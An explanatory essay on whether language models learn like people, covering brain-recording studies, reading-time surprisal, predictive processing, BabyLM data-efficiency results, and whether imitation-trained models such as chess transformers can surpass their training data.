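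A harder test is to have a model choose new sentences that should raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers did this with a GPT-based model of those areas. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose brain data had not been used to build the model. The effects depended most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The match between the model and the brain is therefore real and useful, but its cause is still unknown.

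### The English-to-German problem

Schrimpf and colleagues read the correlation as strong evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, show why this doesn't follow. They tested how well 97 sets of features from language models, grammar-labelling programs and translation systems fitted fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcasts. The sets that were better at predicting the next word again fitted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.85.

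They also measured how well each set of features could be converted into the other 96. This measure of general usefulness correlated with the brain fit at 0.86. Finally, they measured how well each set could reproduce the internal activity of a program that translates English into German, which correlated with the brain fit at 0.78. None of the five listeners spoke fluent German, so this correlation isn't a good reason to conclude that their brains were trying to translate the podcast.

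The simplest explanation is that features that capture a lot about language are useful for almost anything that involves language. Next-word prediction is a good way for a network to find such features, and the brain may have found similar ones another way.

Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2, which are the successive steps of its calculation. Later layers are better at predicting the next word, but in the small version of the model, the ninth of its twelve layers fitted brain activity best. The last layer explained no activity anywhere in the cortex beyond what the ninth already explained. They argue that if some part of the brain represented a prediction of the next word, the last layer should have fitted activity there better than the ninth did.

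This argument is weaker than the German one. The model's last layer prepares scores for about 50,000 tokens, and a brain that expects a certain meaning has no reason to use that format. Antonello and Huth consider it plausible that the brain predicts meaning in this way, but ask supporters of the idea to say what result would count against it. They don't regard their own findings as evidence against prediction in the brain.

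### Hearing "Sherlock" before "Holmes"

The podcast experiment found information about a word before the word arrived, which seems to avoid this problem, but the same result could occur without prediction. If the next word is "Holmes", the brain is probably processing "Sherlock" just before it. A regression that receives the numbers for "Holmes" can therefore learn to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even in a listener who expects nothing.

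Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether this could produce the podcast results. They first repeated the analysis on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and found the same kind of signal before words began. Then they replaced the brain activity with the sound of the speech. The numbers for the next word still predicted the sound that came before it, even though a sound recording can't anticipate anything. As with the brain recordings, the predictions were better for words that were easy to guess from context.

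Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. In one check, they gave every word a random list of numbers, so that related words no longer had similar lists, and removed word pairs that occurred more than once. In another, they subtracted whatever a word's embedding shared with the previous word's. The signal before the word remained, which they took as support for prediction. But when Schönmann and colleagues applied such corrections in their analysis of the sound, the signal remained there too, including in the original podcast. Correcting the embeddings doesn't remove the connections between words in the speech itself, so the regression can still learn them.

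In a second set of MEG recordings, people listened to computer-generated speech in which neighbouring sounds influence each other less. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings.

The test with GPT-2's mistakes probably has the same weakness. GPT-2 calculates its wrong guess from the preceding words, so the numbers for that guess also contain information about what the listener has just heard.

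A referee, whose comments appear in eLife's *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, asked whether people who pick up on these connections are, by definition, predicting. Schönmann and colleagues answered that containing the connections is different from using them to generate an expectation, since even a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies, contains them. They suggest counting brain activity before a word as evidence of prediction only if it reveals more about the word than the sound does. Their MEG recordings didn't pass this test, though they think less noisy ECoG recordings might.

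### Does the brain use the same code in advance?

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, used ten hours of MEG recordings and the same podcast data. They took the regression weights that worked best about 300 milliseconds after a word began and applied them to earlier activity. If the brain had activated its representation of the word in advance, these weights should have worked on that activity too. The weights worked only just before the word, and could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the earlier signal.

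In a further test, they gave the regression the embeddings of upcoming words along with the current one. This brought no improvement until the listener had heard those words. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) had reported such an improvement in fMRI recordings of 304 people, and took it as a sign that the brain predicts several words ahead. But their analysis averaged the words over intervals of 1.5 seconds, about four words at the podcast's speed, so information about neighbouring words could easily mix.

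A referee of eLife's *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objects that a prediction need not look like the response to the word. The brain might represent a range of probable meanings, then transform that representation when the word arrives. Azizpour and colleagues accept this as a limit on the test with the weights, but reply that upcoming words should have improved the regression however the brain encoded its predictions, as long as they could be decoded linearly. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that listeners usually expect the word that comes. People who worked through the podcast's transcript guessed only 28 percent of the words correctly, so even if the brain does predict, the average signal might be weak.

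*Open reviews* (2025), by a co-author of the podcast study, responds to another criticism, that some studies in the field test their regressions on moments adjacent to those they were fitted on, which makes success too easy. The podcast study used separate continuous stretches of the recording for fitting and testing. This protects against false results from adjacent moments, but not against those from connections between words, which are the same in every stretch.

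Later work with stricter controls finds less than the early studies did. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) used features from eight language models to predict ECoG recordings from the podcast and similar recordings from another collection. Only 67 of 432 tests met a controlled standard for predicting brain activity, and Jia doesn't treat even those as evidence that brains and models compute in the same way. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello's (2026) commentary on Schönmann's study, calls for experiments that intervene on the brain, because all of these analyses only measure correlations. Nobody can yet change the word a listener expects in the way that Li and colleagues changed the board represented inside Othello-GPT.

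### Surprise and reading speed

Another, much older kind of evidence comes from how easily people process different words in a story. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) cites a story in which a hiker with cold, wet feet swears never again to buy a cheap pair of something. People process "boots" more easily than "jeans" as the next word. Researchers express this difference using surprisal, minus the logarithm of a word's probability in its context. If a model gives "boots" a probability of 1/2 and "jeans" 1/1,024, their surprisals are 1 bit and 10 bits. The loss in next-token training is the average surprisal.

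Researchers measure reading time by tracking readers' eyes or having them press a key to see each new word. In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found that reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal. Halving a word's probability therefore slows the reader by about the same amount whether the word was likely or unlikely to begin with. Surprisal also predicts the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word, according to the review *Linguistics and human brain*.

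These effects all occur after the word appears, so they don't prove that anyone predicted it. A reader might slow down at "jeans" because they expected "boots", or because "jeans" is harder to fit into the story once they have read it. Schönmann and colleagues point out that surprisal was originally a measure of how hard a word is to fit into a sentence's grammar.

Some experiments do find signs that the brain predicts a word before it arrives. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* describes a "readiness potential", a slow build-up of brain activity that appears only when the context strongly narrows down the next word. Azizpour and colleagues mention another study in which brain activity just before a very predictable noun showed whether it would name something living, though the noun came after a one-second pause, which may have encouraged people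 to guess. Chiu, Hubbard and Federmeier (2026), summarizing earlier work in *Probing Prediction‐Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm*, report that the brain also has a distinct response to failed predictions. In conversation, people reply with almost no gap, which would be impossible if they started preparing an answer only after the other person finished.

Together, these findings make it very likely that people predict words when the context allows it. It is much less certain whether they predict every word, as a language model does.

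Language models also predict differently from readers. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared models of several sizes and found that the larger ones predicted text better, but their surprisal fitted reading times worse. The larger models predicted names and other rare words too well to match readers, who still slowed down for them. Later work by the same group confirmed that rare words cause much of the mismatch, and found that the fit was best after a model had trained on about two billion tokens, far fewer than large models use.

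This seems to contradict Schrimpf and colleagues, who found that models that were better at predicting the next word also matched reading times better. But they fitted a regression to the models' internal activity, which consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word, and a regression can pick out whichever of those numbers track reading times. Surprisal is a single number, so it allows no such selection. A large model may therefore contain most of the features that matter to a reader and still make predictions that no reader would make. More training makes the model better than people at predicting the next word, as in the guessing experiments of Shlegeris and colleagues, and so makes its predictions less like theirs.

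### Predictive processing as a theory of the brain

The idea that the brain predicts goes well beyond language. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes an influential predictive model of vision that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. In their model, connections from higher to lower areas carry predictions, and connections in the other direction carry only the errors in those predictions.

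The model developed features found in real visual systems without anyone building them in. For instance, some cells respond less to a line when it continues beyond the small area they cover. This makes sense if the cells signal prediction errors, because a line that continues is easy to predict from its surroundings.

*A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* applies the same scheme to language. Its levels run from sounds at the bottom, through syllables, words and phrases, to meaning at the top. Each level predicts the one below and receives the errors in those predictions. Language models process text without this constant exchange, because the computation for each token runs through the layers in one direction.

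The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the theory to action. In his view, living things act to keep their surprise low, and moving is another way of making a prediction come true. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy developed predictive processing into a general account of the mind. Hohwy describes the brain as testing hypotheses about causes it can't observe directly, while Clark puts more weight on the body and what it does in the world.

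A well-known objection is that a creature whose only aim was to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and others reply that an animal's body leads it to expect food, warmth and movement, so a long stay in the dark would be very surprising for it. This answers the objection, but if every need counts as an expectation, the theory can describe almost any behaviour after the fact. Antonello and Huth raise a similar problem for language, where they find few phenomena that only predictive coding explains.

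### Alexander's levels

In February 2026 Scott Alexander used predictive processing to argue that "just a next-token predictor" is a confusion of levels. On the levels where a language model is a predictor, he writes, so are people, and on the levels where people aren't, neither is the model. His comparison looks roughly like this:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the learner | Evolution | AI companies |
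| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | A world model and ordinary reasoning | A world model and ordinary reasoning |
| How the parts work | Doughnut-shaped patterns in cells that track location | Spiral patterns that track position in a line of text |

A child learns to add partly because adding correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but an adult adding up a bill isn't trying to predict a teacher. In the same way, Alexander argues, next-token training may produce a system that does arithmetic, and we learn little about the steps of the calculation from a description of the training. The spirals in the table come from Anthropic's research on how Claude determines where to break a line of text. The model represents its position in the line along a six-dimensional spiral and rotates such spirals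 to compare numbers.

The conclusion that a training goal doesn't rule out thinking holds up well even without the neuroscience. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet a monk can use the resulting brain to choose celibacy, and a mathematician can use it to prove theorems. A learner's abilities may therefore look nothing like the goal that shaped them. The Othello experiments show this directly in a language model.

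The claim that people and models learn in nearly the same way is much less secure. Astral Codex Ten calls prediction in the brain a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token training. Antonello says that how the brain learns is perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience, and that predictive coding is one prominent theory among several. The brain recordings don't settle the question, because they show adults understanding a story, and adults could constantly predict words that they learned in some other way.

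Alexander's second row also leaves out reward. A perfect predictor of sensations would foresee the burn from a hot stove but have no reason to move its hand. People and animals learn from pain, food and approval, and some brain cells signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected. This is also a prediction error, but it is about how good something is, and it changes what the animal does next. Alexander places survival and reproduction on the level of evolution, but evolution gave animals reward signals that teach them throughout their lives, so reward belongs next to prediction among the ways people learn. The comparison is therefore weakest for base models, since finished products have usually had reinforcement learning as well.

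Commenters on Astral Codex Ten raised the related objection that people have motives for what they say and judge it before they say it. More generally, people's actions change what they sense next. A child who wonders what happens to a dropped spoon can drop it again. A model in pretraining can't run such an experiment, as Millidge pointed out, and a model in use doesn't normally change its weights in response to what happens.

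Alexander could reply with Friston's theory, which treats action as a form of prediction. On this view, a thirsty woman expects not to be thirsty, and drinks to make the expectation true. But she is changing her body to match her expectation, whereas next-token training changes the model so that its predictions better match the text. So people show that a general intelligence can learn partly by prediction of the kind used in next-token training, but they aren't an example of one that learned by it alone.

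### Thought outside the language areas

Schrimpf and colleagues took their recordings from the language network, a set of areas on the left side of the brain that respond much more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Language models matched this network better than other parts of the brain, but the network doesn't do most of a person's thinking.

In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. Some people lose almost all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. Brain scans of healthy people show that the language network responds little when they do sums or solve puzzles, while other areas become active. There are also people with severe intellectual disabilities who speak fluently. An adult brain can evidently reason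 without its language areas, though language is still useful for thinking, because people learn a great deal through it and use it to work through problems.

A sceptic could conclude that training on language yields something like the brain's language network and nothing more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarizes research showing that language models master the rules and patterns of language more reliably than its practical uses, which partly supports this view.

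But the location of thought in the brain doesn't determine what a network can learn from text. People use brain areas outside the language network when they write about chess and algebra, so text contains the results of that thinking, and a model can learn from them. A network could also develop its own division of labour. When researchers applied the neuroscientists' test for language areas to 18 language models, they found units that respond selectively to language, so other units could do other work.

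The separation makes the task harder in one way. If people do much of their thinking without words, their writing will often leave out the steps that led to a conclusion, and missing steps made the star puzzle so hard to learn.

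## How much language a child hears and how much a model reads

Language models are trained on far more language than children hear, which one would not expect if the two learned in nearly the same way, as Scott Alexander argues. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Developers of the leading closed models generally keep their figures secret, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Qwen3, its open model family of 2025. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 540,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of five.

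The amount of speech a child hears is uncertain. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* cites an estimate of a few hours to several thousand hours a year, depending on what counts as useful for learning. At the speed of the podcast in Goldstein's experiment, a thousand hours contain about 10 million words. Even if children heard five times that, the ratio of the model's words to the child's would still be over 100,000. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, and it has widened since because developers train models on more text.

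The ratio is an unfair comparison in one respect, because Qwen3's training text covers more than a hundred languages as well as programming and mathematics, and the model learns skills from it that five-year-olds don't have, such as writing software. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and test what it has learned.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Researchers have run such a test, the BabyLM Challenge, every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a collection of text, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Transcripts of conversations with children make up a little over a quarter of the collection, and most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia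 articles. Entrants may substitute other text of the same length.

At first the challenge also set no limit on how many times a model could be trained on the same text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the 2023 winner processed about as many samples as BERT, a 2018 Google model, from a collection about 3 percent as large. Since 2025 the organisers have allowed roughly ten passes through the text, which is still generous because a child hears each remark once.

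The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model is right on a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual adults score close to 90 percent, and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

The table shows the winners' BLiMP scores in percent, as Bazin and colleagues list them, with GPT-2 for comparison. The last row is provisional. Its first figure is the best score among the leading entries on the public leaderboard of 8 September, reproduced in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its second figure is the best score on the leaderboard of 6 May, from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

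| Edition | Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 80 | 85 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 81 or 71 | 86 |
| 2025 | AMLM-Hard Decay / Simple Diffusion | 71 | 77 |
| For comparison | GPT-2 | 66 | 75 |
| 2026, provisional | Best leaderboard entry | 73 | 81 |

Bazin and colleagues give both figures for the smaller GPT-BERT, and the lower one may belong to a version retrained with fewer passes. The fall in 2025 probably also reflects the limit on passes, since extra computation was associated with higher scores the year before. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules. Its best version averaged 63.0 on a wider set of language tasks, compared with 58.4 for that year's winner in the Strict track.

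Most of the winning ideas changed the network or the training task. In ELC-BERT, each layer takes in a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-BERT combines next-token prediction with masked prediction, in which the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The 2025 winner trained on 10 million words more often hid words it predicted poorly than words it predicted well.

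Bazin and colleagues conclude that masked models learn grammar better than next-token predictors. But GPT-2's low scores may be due more to its design and settings than to next-token prediction. Charpentier and colleagues trained one GPT-BERT with about 94 percent of the weight on next-token prediction and another with about 94 percent on masked prediction. Tested in the same way, the first averaged 62.0 on the language tasks, the second averaged 63.0, and GPT-2 averaged 55.4.

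The word limits also leave out some help from larger models. A third of the text that trained the winning GPT-BERT came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a language model. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a language model to summarise and translate their training text. Their entry ranked first in the 2026 multilingual track when they submitted it. The limit counts the rewritten words but not the vast amount of text that the larger model had been trained on.

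### What a hundred million words don't teach

Some entries in BabyLM's Strict track do about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta trained on vastly more text. Models can therefore learn basic grammar from a tiny fraction of the text that developers use. Wilcox (2025) and other BabyLM organisers concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in ways that resemble a child's learning.

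The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still get right. English speakers turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question by moving the main verb's "does" to the front, which gives "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A learner who had noticed only that questions begin with a word like "does" might move the first such word and ask "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to rule out such mistakes and must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Models trained on 10 million words of transcribed talk with children tended not to follow the correct rule, and a GPT-2 model scored barely above chance on a related test after training on either 10 million or 50 million words.

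Other gaps concern the use of language. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that even the best early BabyLM entries failed to produce and understand basic questions, as children can by the age of two. In the 2026 results that Yang and colleagues list, the leading small models scored between 17 and 29 percent at keeping track of objects as they moved. The 2025 version of that test offered five answers, so guessing would have scored about 20 percent.

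Small models also learn poorly from examples placed in their input. Learning this way matters for general intelligence because it lets a finished model handle a task it wasn't trained on. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal circuits for such learning form only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The lower figure is almost 40 times what a child has heard by age five.

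### Sixty-one hours from one child's head

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on some of what a child saw as well as what he heard, in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. The child, Sam, wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the footage, about 1 percent of his waking time.

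Their model learned to match video frames with speech, not to predict the next token. One network turned the frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same for transcripts of what people said at those moments. Training made the two lists more alike when a frame and an utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the word and the sight end up with similar lists.

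In the main test, the model received a word and had to pick the matching picture out of four. It was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise meaningfully from less input than they get, and the result supports this claim for naming everyday objects.

But the test covers only a small part of language. It leaves out grammar and words that can't be pictured, such as "tomorrow". Anna Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, points out that the model struggled with objects in unfamiliar scenes. The model also had help from transcripts that had already divided the sound into words, and from a camera that moved with Sam's head, so that he partly chose what the model saw.

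### Why children need fewer words

Children's advantage probably doesn't come from parents using words that are especially easy to learn from. Bazin and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either conversation with children or Wikipedia, and both scored 61 percent on BLiMP. They also found no consistent benefit from child-directed speech in other studies. The advantage could come from what a transcript leaves out, or from the learner.

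A transcript leaves out everything the child sees and touches. Yet BabyLM entries that trained on images as well as text never beat the organisers' own baseline models. This is weak evidence that sensory input doesn't help with learning language, because Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may have limited those entries' performance. But children born blind become fluent speakers, so sight can't be essential, even if touch and movement help.

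It also leaves out the parent's response. In one 2025 entry, a Llama model graded stories written by a smaller model, which learned from the grades. No entry in the interactive track, including this one, beat the best text-only models. But grading a story is not much like naming the cup a child reaches for, so social teaching may still matter a great deal. It is less clear how much deliberate teaching children need. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. They also cite evidence that English-learning children gain much less from overhearing speech than from being spoken to.

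Children also influence what they hear. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes a framework by the psycholinguist Caroline Rowland and colleagues, in which pointing, crawling and babbling constantly create new chances to learn. A child who points at a dog hears the word while she is already paying attention to the animal. BabyLM offers some indirect support, because methods that use the model's own predictions to choose what it trains on have had clear effects, while ordering the training text from simple to complex has not reliably helped.

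The learning rule may matter as well. Yang and colleagues describe a passage in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. Asked where the key is, a model may answer "drawer" because "key" and "drawer" often appear together. If nearby words usually reveal the answer, training rarely rewards the model for using the earlier sentence, much as the star puzzle rewarded copying. Their leading 2026 entry hid more of these nearby clues during training, but this raised its overall score only from 42.02 to 42.25, closing very little of the gap.

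Bazin and colleagues caution that the BabyLM results do not settle whether Chomsky was right. The models have no built-in grammar and fail, but a learner with better general methods might succeed without it. The results do suggest that much of the difference between children and models is in how children learn, including how they direct their own attention.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

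A common reply is that children don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps we should compare a newborn with a pretrained model, and childhood with a short fine-tuning run.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four possible letters, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. If the genome only set the strengths of these connections, it would have one bit for every 16,000 of them. Pretraining, by contrast, sets every weight in a language model individually.

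Shannon's experiments suggest that English carries about 1 bit per letter, or 6 bits per word with the space, so the whole genome could hold the information in about a billion words. Qwen3 was trained on 27,000 times as many. The share of the genome available for language must be far smaller, because most of the genome seems to have no function that natural selection preserves, and the rest also has to build the liver and the immune system. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our genome and don't learn to talk. Evolution also couldn't have stored English vocabulary, because the language is much too young.

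So evolution can't have filled the brain with detailed knowledge the way pretraining fills a model, but it could have supplied a much better learner. The code that defines a transformer fits in a few kilobytes, and small changes to such code produced most of the progress in BabyLM. An interest in faces and voices, or a bias towards certain kinds of grammar, might likewise take few bits to specify and spare a child from needing to hear billions of words. Evolution may have needed an enormous number of lives to find those bits, but the child inherits only the result.

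This version of the reply is plausible, but it doesn't support the claim that children and models learn alike. If evolution gave children a better learning rule, then children and models learn by different rules. In his own table, Alexander also pairs evolution with the AI companies that design a model, not with its pretraining.

### When data are plentiful, and when they aren't

The gap is therefore strong evidence against a close similarity between how children and models learn, even if the brain does learn partly by prediction. But it isn't evidence that next-token prediction can't lead to general intelligence. A method that uses data inefficiently can still produce a high level of ability when there is enough text, and current models can already answer far more questions about law or chemistry than any child.

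Inefficient learning matters more where text is scarce, as in a new field of research or the unwritten routines of one company, and general intelligence includes solving new problems of this kind. But a person who takes up a new field at thirty has already heard some 300 million words, so the comparison with a newborn is misleading here. A large pretrained model can also pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its input, as Chinchilla did with pixels, and it then learns far more efficiently than it did in pretraining.

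What a model learns from its input normally disappears with that input, because the model's weights don't change. A new employee who learns on Monday why a customer was angry still knows it on Friday and gradually gets better at the job. Developers imitate this by letting a model save notes and read them later. Notes work well for facts but less well for a skill that takes months of practice, since people can seldom write down most of what they have learned.

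Further training would change the weights, but it can damage what the model has already learned. Yang and colleagues found that teaching a small model one kind of relation could make it worse at ordinary language. To prevent this, they rewarded the model for keeping its old predictions on ordinary text while it learned the new material. Learning by next-token prediction need not stop when a product is released. Developers could keep training a model on each day's conversations with the same loss, if they could prevent it from losing old skills or picking up its users' mistakes.

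## Chess models trained on weak players: can a predictor surpass its data?

A model that kept learning from its users' conversations would often learn from people who know less than it does. Critics of language models think pretraining already has this problem. In their view, a model trained to imitate people can at best equal them.

A perfect predictor of human text would reproduce people's mistakes as often as they make them. If 60 percent of the people who answer a riddle online get it wrong, a perfect predictor would give 60 percent of its probability to wrong answers. A larger network or more training text brings the model closer to that 60 percent, but doesn't make it more accurate than the people it predicts.

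In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Ilya Sutskever, who rejected it. Sutskever argued that good prediction requires understanding, and that if a model understands what makes people write as they do, you could ask it what someone with far more insight than any real person would do. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would extrapolate from ordinary people. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

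### Better than anyone in the training games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on chess, where ratings give a simple measure of skill. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 percent against them.

The researchers used about a billion games from the free chess site Lichess. They trained three small transformers, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models learned to predict each game as text, one character at a time, without being given the rules, the board position or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three difficulty levels. A model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

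At a temperature close to zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450 to 1,500, and the model trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. Both therefore played better than anyone whose games they had learned from, but only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature changes only how a move is picked from the model's probabilities.

### A vote among players

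Lowering the temperature helps because it works like a vote. Suppose that in some position every player chooses the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of twelve worse moves, each 5 percent of the time. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 does the same. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives the best move a weight of 0.16 and the others 0.0025 each. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the model plays the best move 84 percent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one.

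If the players instead make the same mistake whenever they miss the best move, such as taking a pawn that costs them their queen, the bad move becomes the most common choice, at 60 percent. Lowering the temperature then makes the model play worse than the players it was trained on.

| Temperature | Best move, scattered mistakes | Best move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
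| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move, a perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player, because its average result is the average of the players' results. At a low enough temperature, it beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most popular move would beat that player.

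In real games, players rarely vote on the same position, because most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data. For the vote to work, the model has to apply what it learned from similar positions, which requires some grasp of chess. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal activity differed depending on which side was winning, although nobody had labelled the positions that way.

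The researchers also used Stockfish to check the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1,000. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 29.6 percent of the time at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions by over 5 points. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

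### Why the gain disappeared

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, so cancelling out the mistakes leaves play at the 1,500 level. The same isn't true of a player rated 1,500 compared with one rated 2,000. If the stronger players' remaining weaknesses are mostly things that none of them understand, a vote among those players can't correct the weaknesses.

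To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves varied less in the collections that included stronger players, which fits the explanation. But variety can come from several good moves as well as from scattered mistakes, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions seldom repeat. Both successful models stopped at around 1,500, so a simpler explanation may be that a network this small, playing without a board, can't get much further whatever games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

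Zhang and colleagues caution that cancelling out players' errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. In the simplified setting, the winning move is always one that the players choose often.

They also mention Decision Transformer, a model closer to what Sutskever had in mind. It learned from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with how well it went. Researchers could then ask for a better result than any in the training data and sometimes get one. Web text has no such reliable labels, and Millidge objects that a predictor may continue a page that claims to quote a genius as if an ordinary person had written it. Extrapolation also needs a trend in the data. If better players leave fewer pieces unprotected, a model can extrapolate to still better players who leave even fewer, but it can't learn an endgame technique this way if no player in the data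 uses it.

### Pooling what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways for a model to surpass its sources. They invented a world of people and places, gave simulated experts different knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Because the facts were fictional, the models couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

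The first experiment reproduced the voting effect. Each of 100 experts knew 20 percent of the facts and made random errors about the rest, yet the model answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly.

A model can also outperform the people it learned from if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly and 10 percent of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of both. If each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, a model that copies this mixture scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, even without a lower sampling temperature.

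Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for this in the case of two experts, A and B. Let r be an expert's chance of being right on a question and g the expert's share of the text about it. The model can beat both only if the average of

(r_A − r_B) × (g_A − g_B)

over all the test questions is positive. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equally about both subjects, it would be zero, and the model would score 50 percent like them.

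In the experiments, this worked even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Shared misconceptions among non-experts do less damage than they would in a vote, as long as non-experts write less on the subject than experts do. On the web, that condition probably holds better for cryptography than for nutrition.

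The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know that Mara was born in Tolvia, and another that the capital of Tolvia is Drenn, but neither can name the capital of Mara's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. It correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge. A shortcut based on which answers were most common would score 20 percent.

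Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and more varied wording of the single facts raised it to 37 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate answer, "Tolvia", it got over 60 percent right. Writing out the steps had also helped with the star puzzle.

If "human data cap ability" means that a model can't do better than the best person in its data, these experiments refute it. The evidence is less clear on the other reading, that a model can't go beyond what people collectively know. Nobody in the simulation knew the capital of Mara's birthplace, but the answer followed from facts that people did know. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, which would require a model to acquire an ability that none of its sources had, and the best evidence for that comes from Go.

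### AlphaGo, with and without human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to predict experts' moves using 30 million positions from human games. The resulting network predicted the moves correctly 57 percent of the time. It then improved through reinforcement learning, playing games against itself, until it won 80 percent of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

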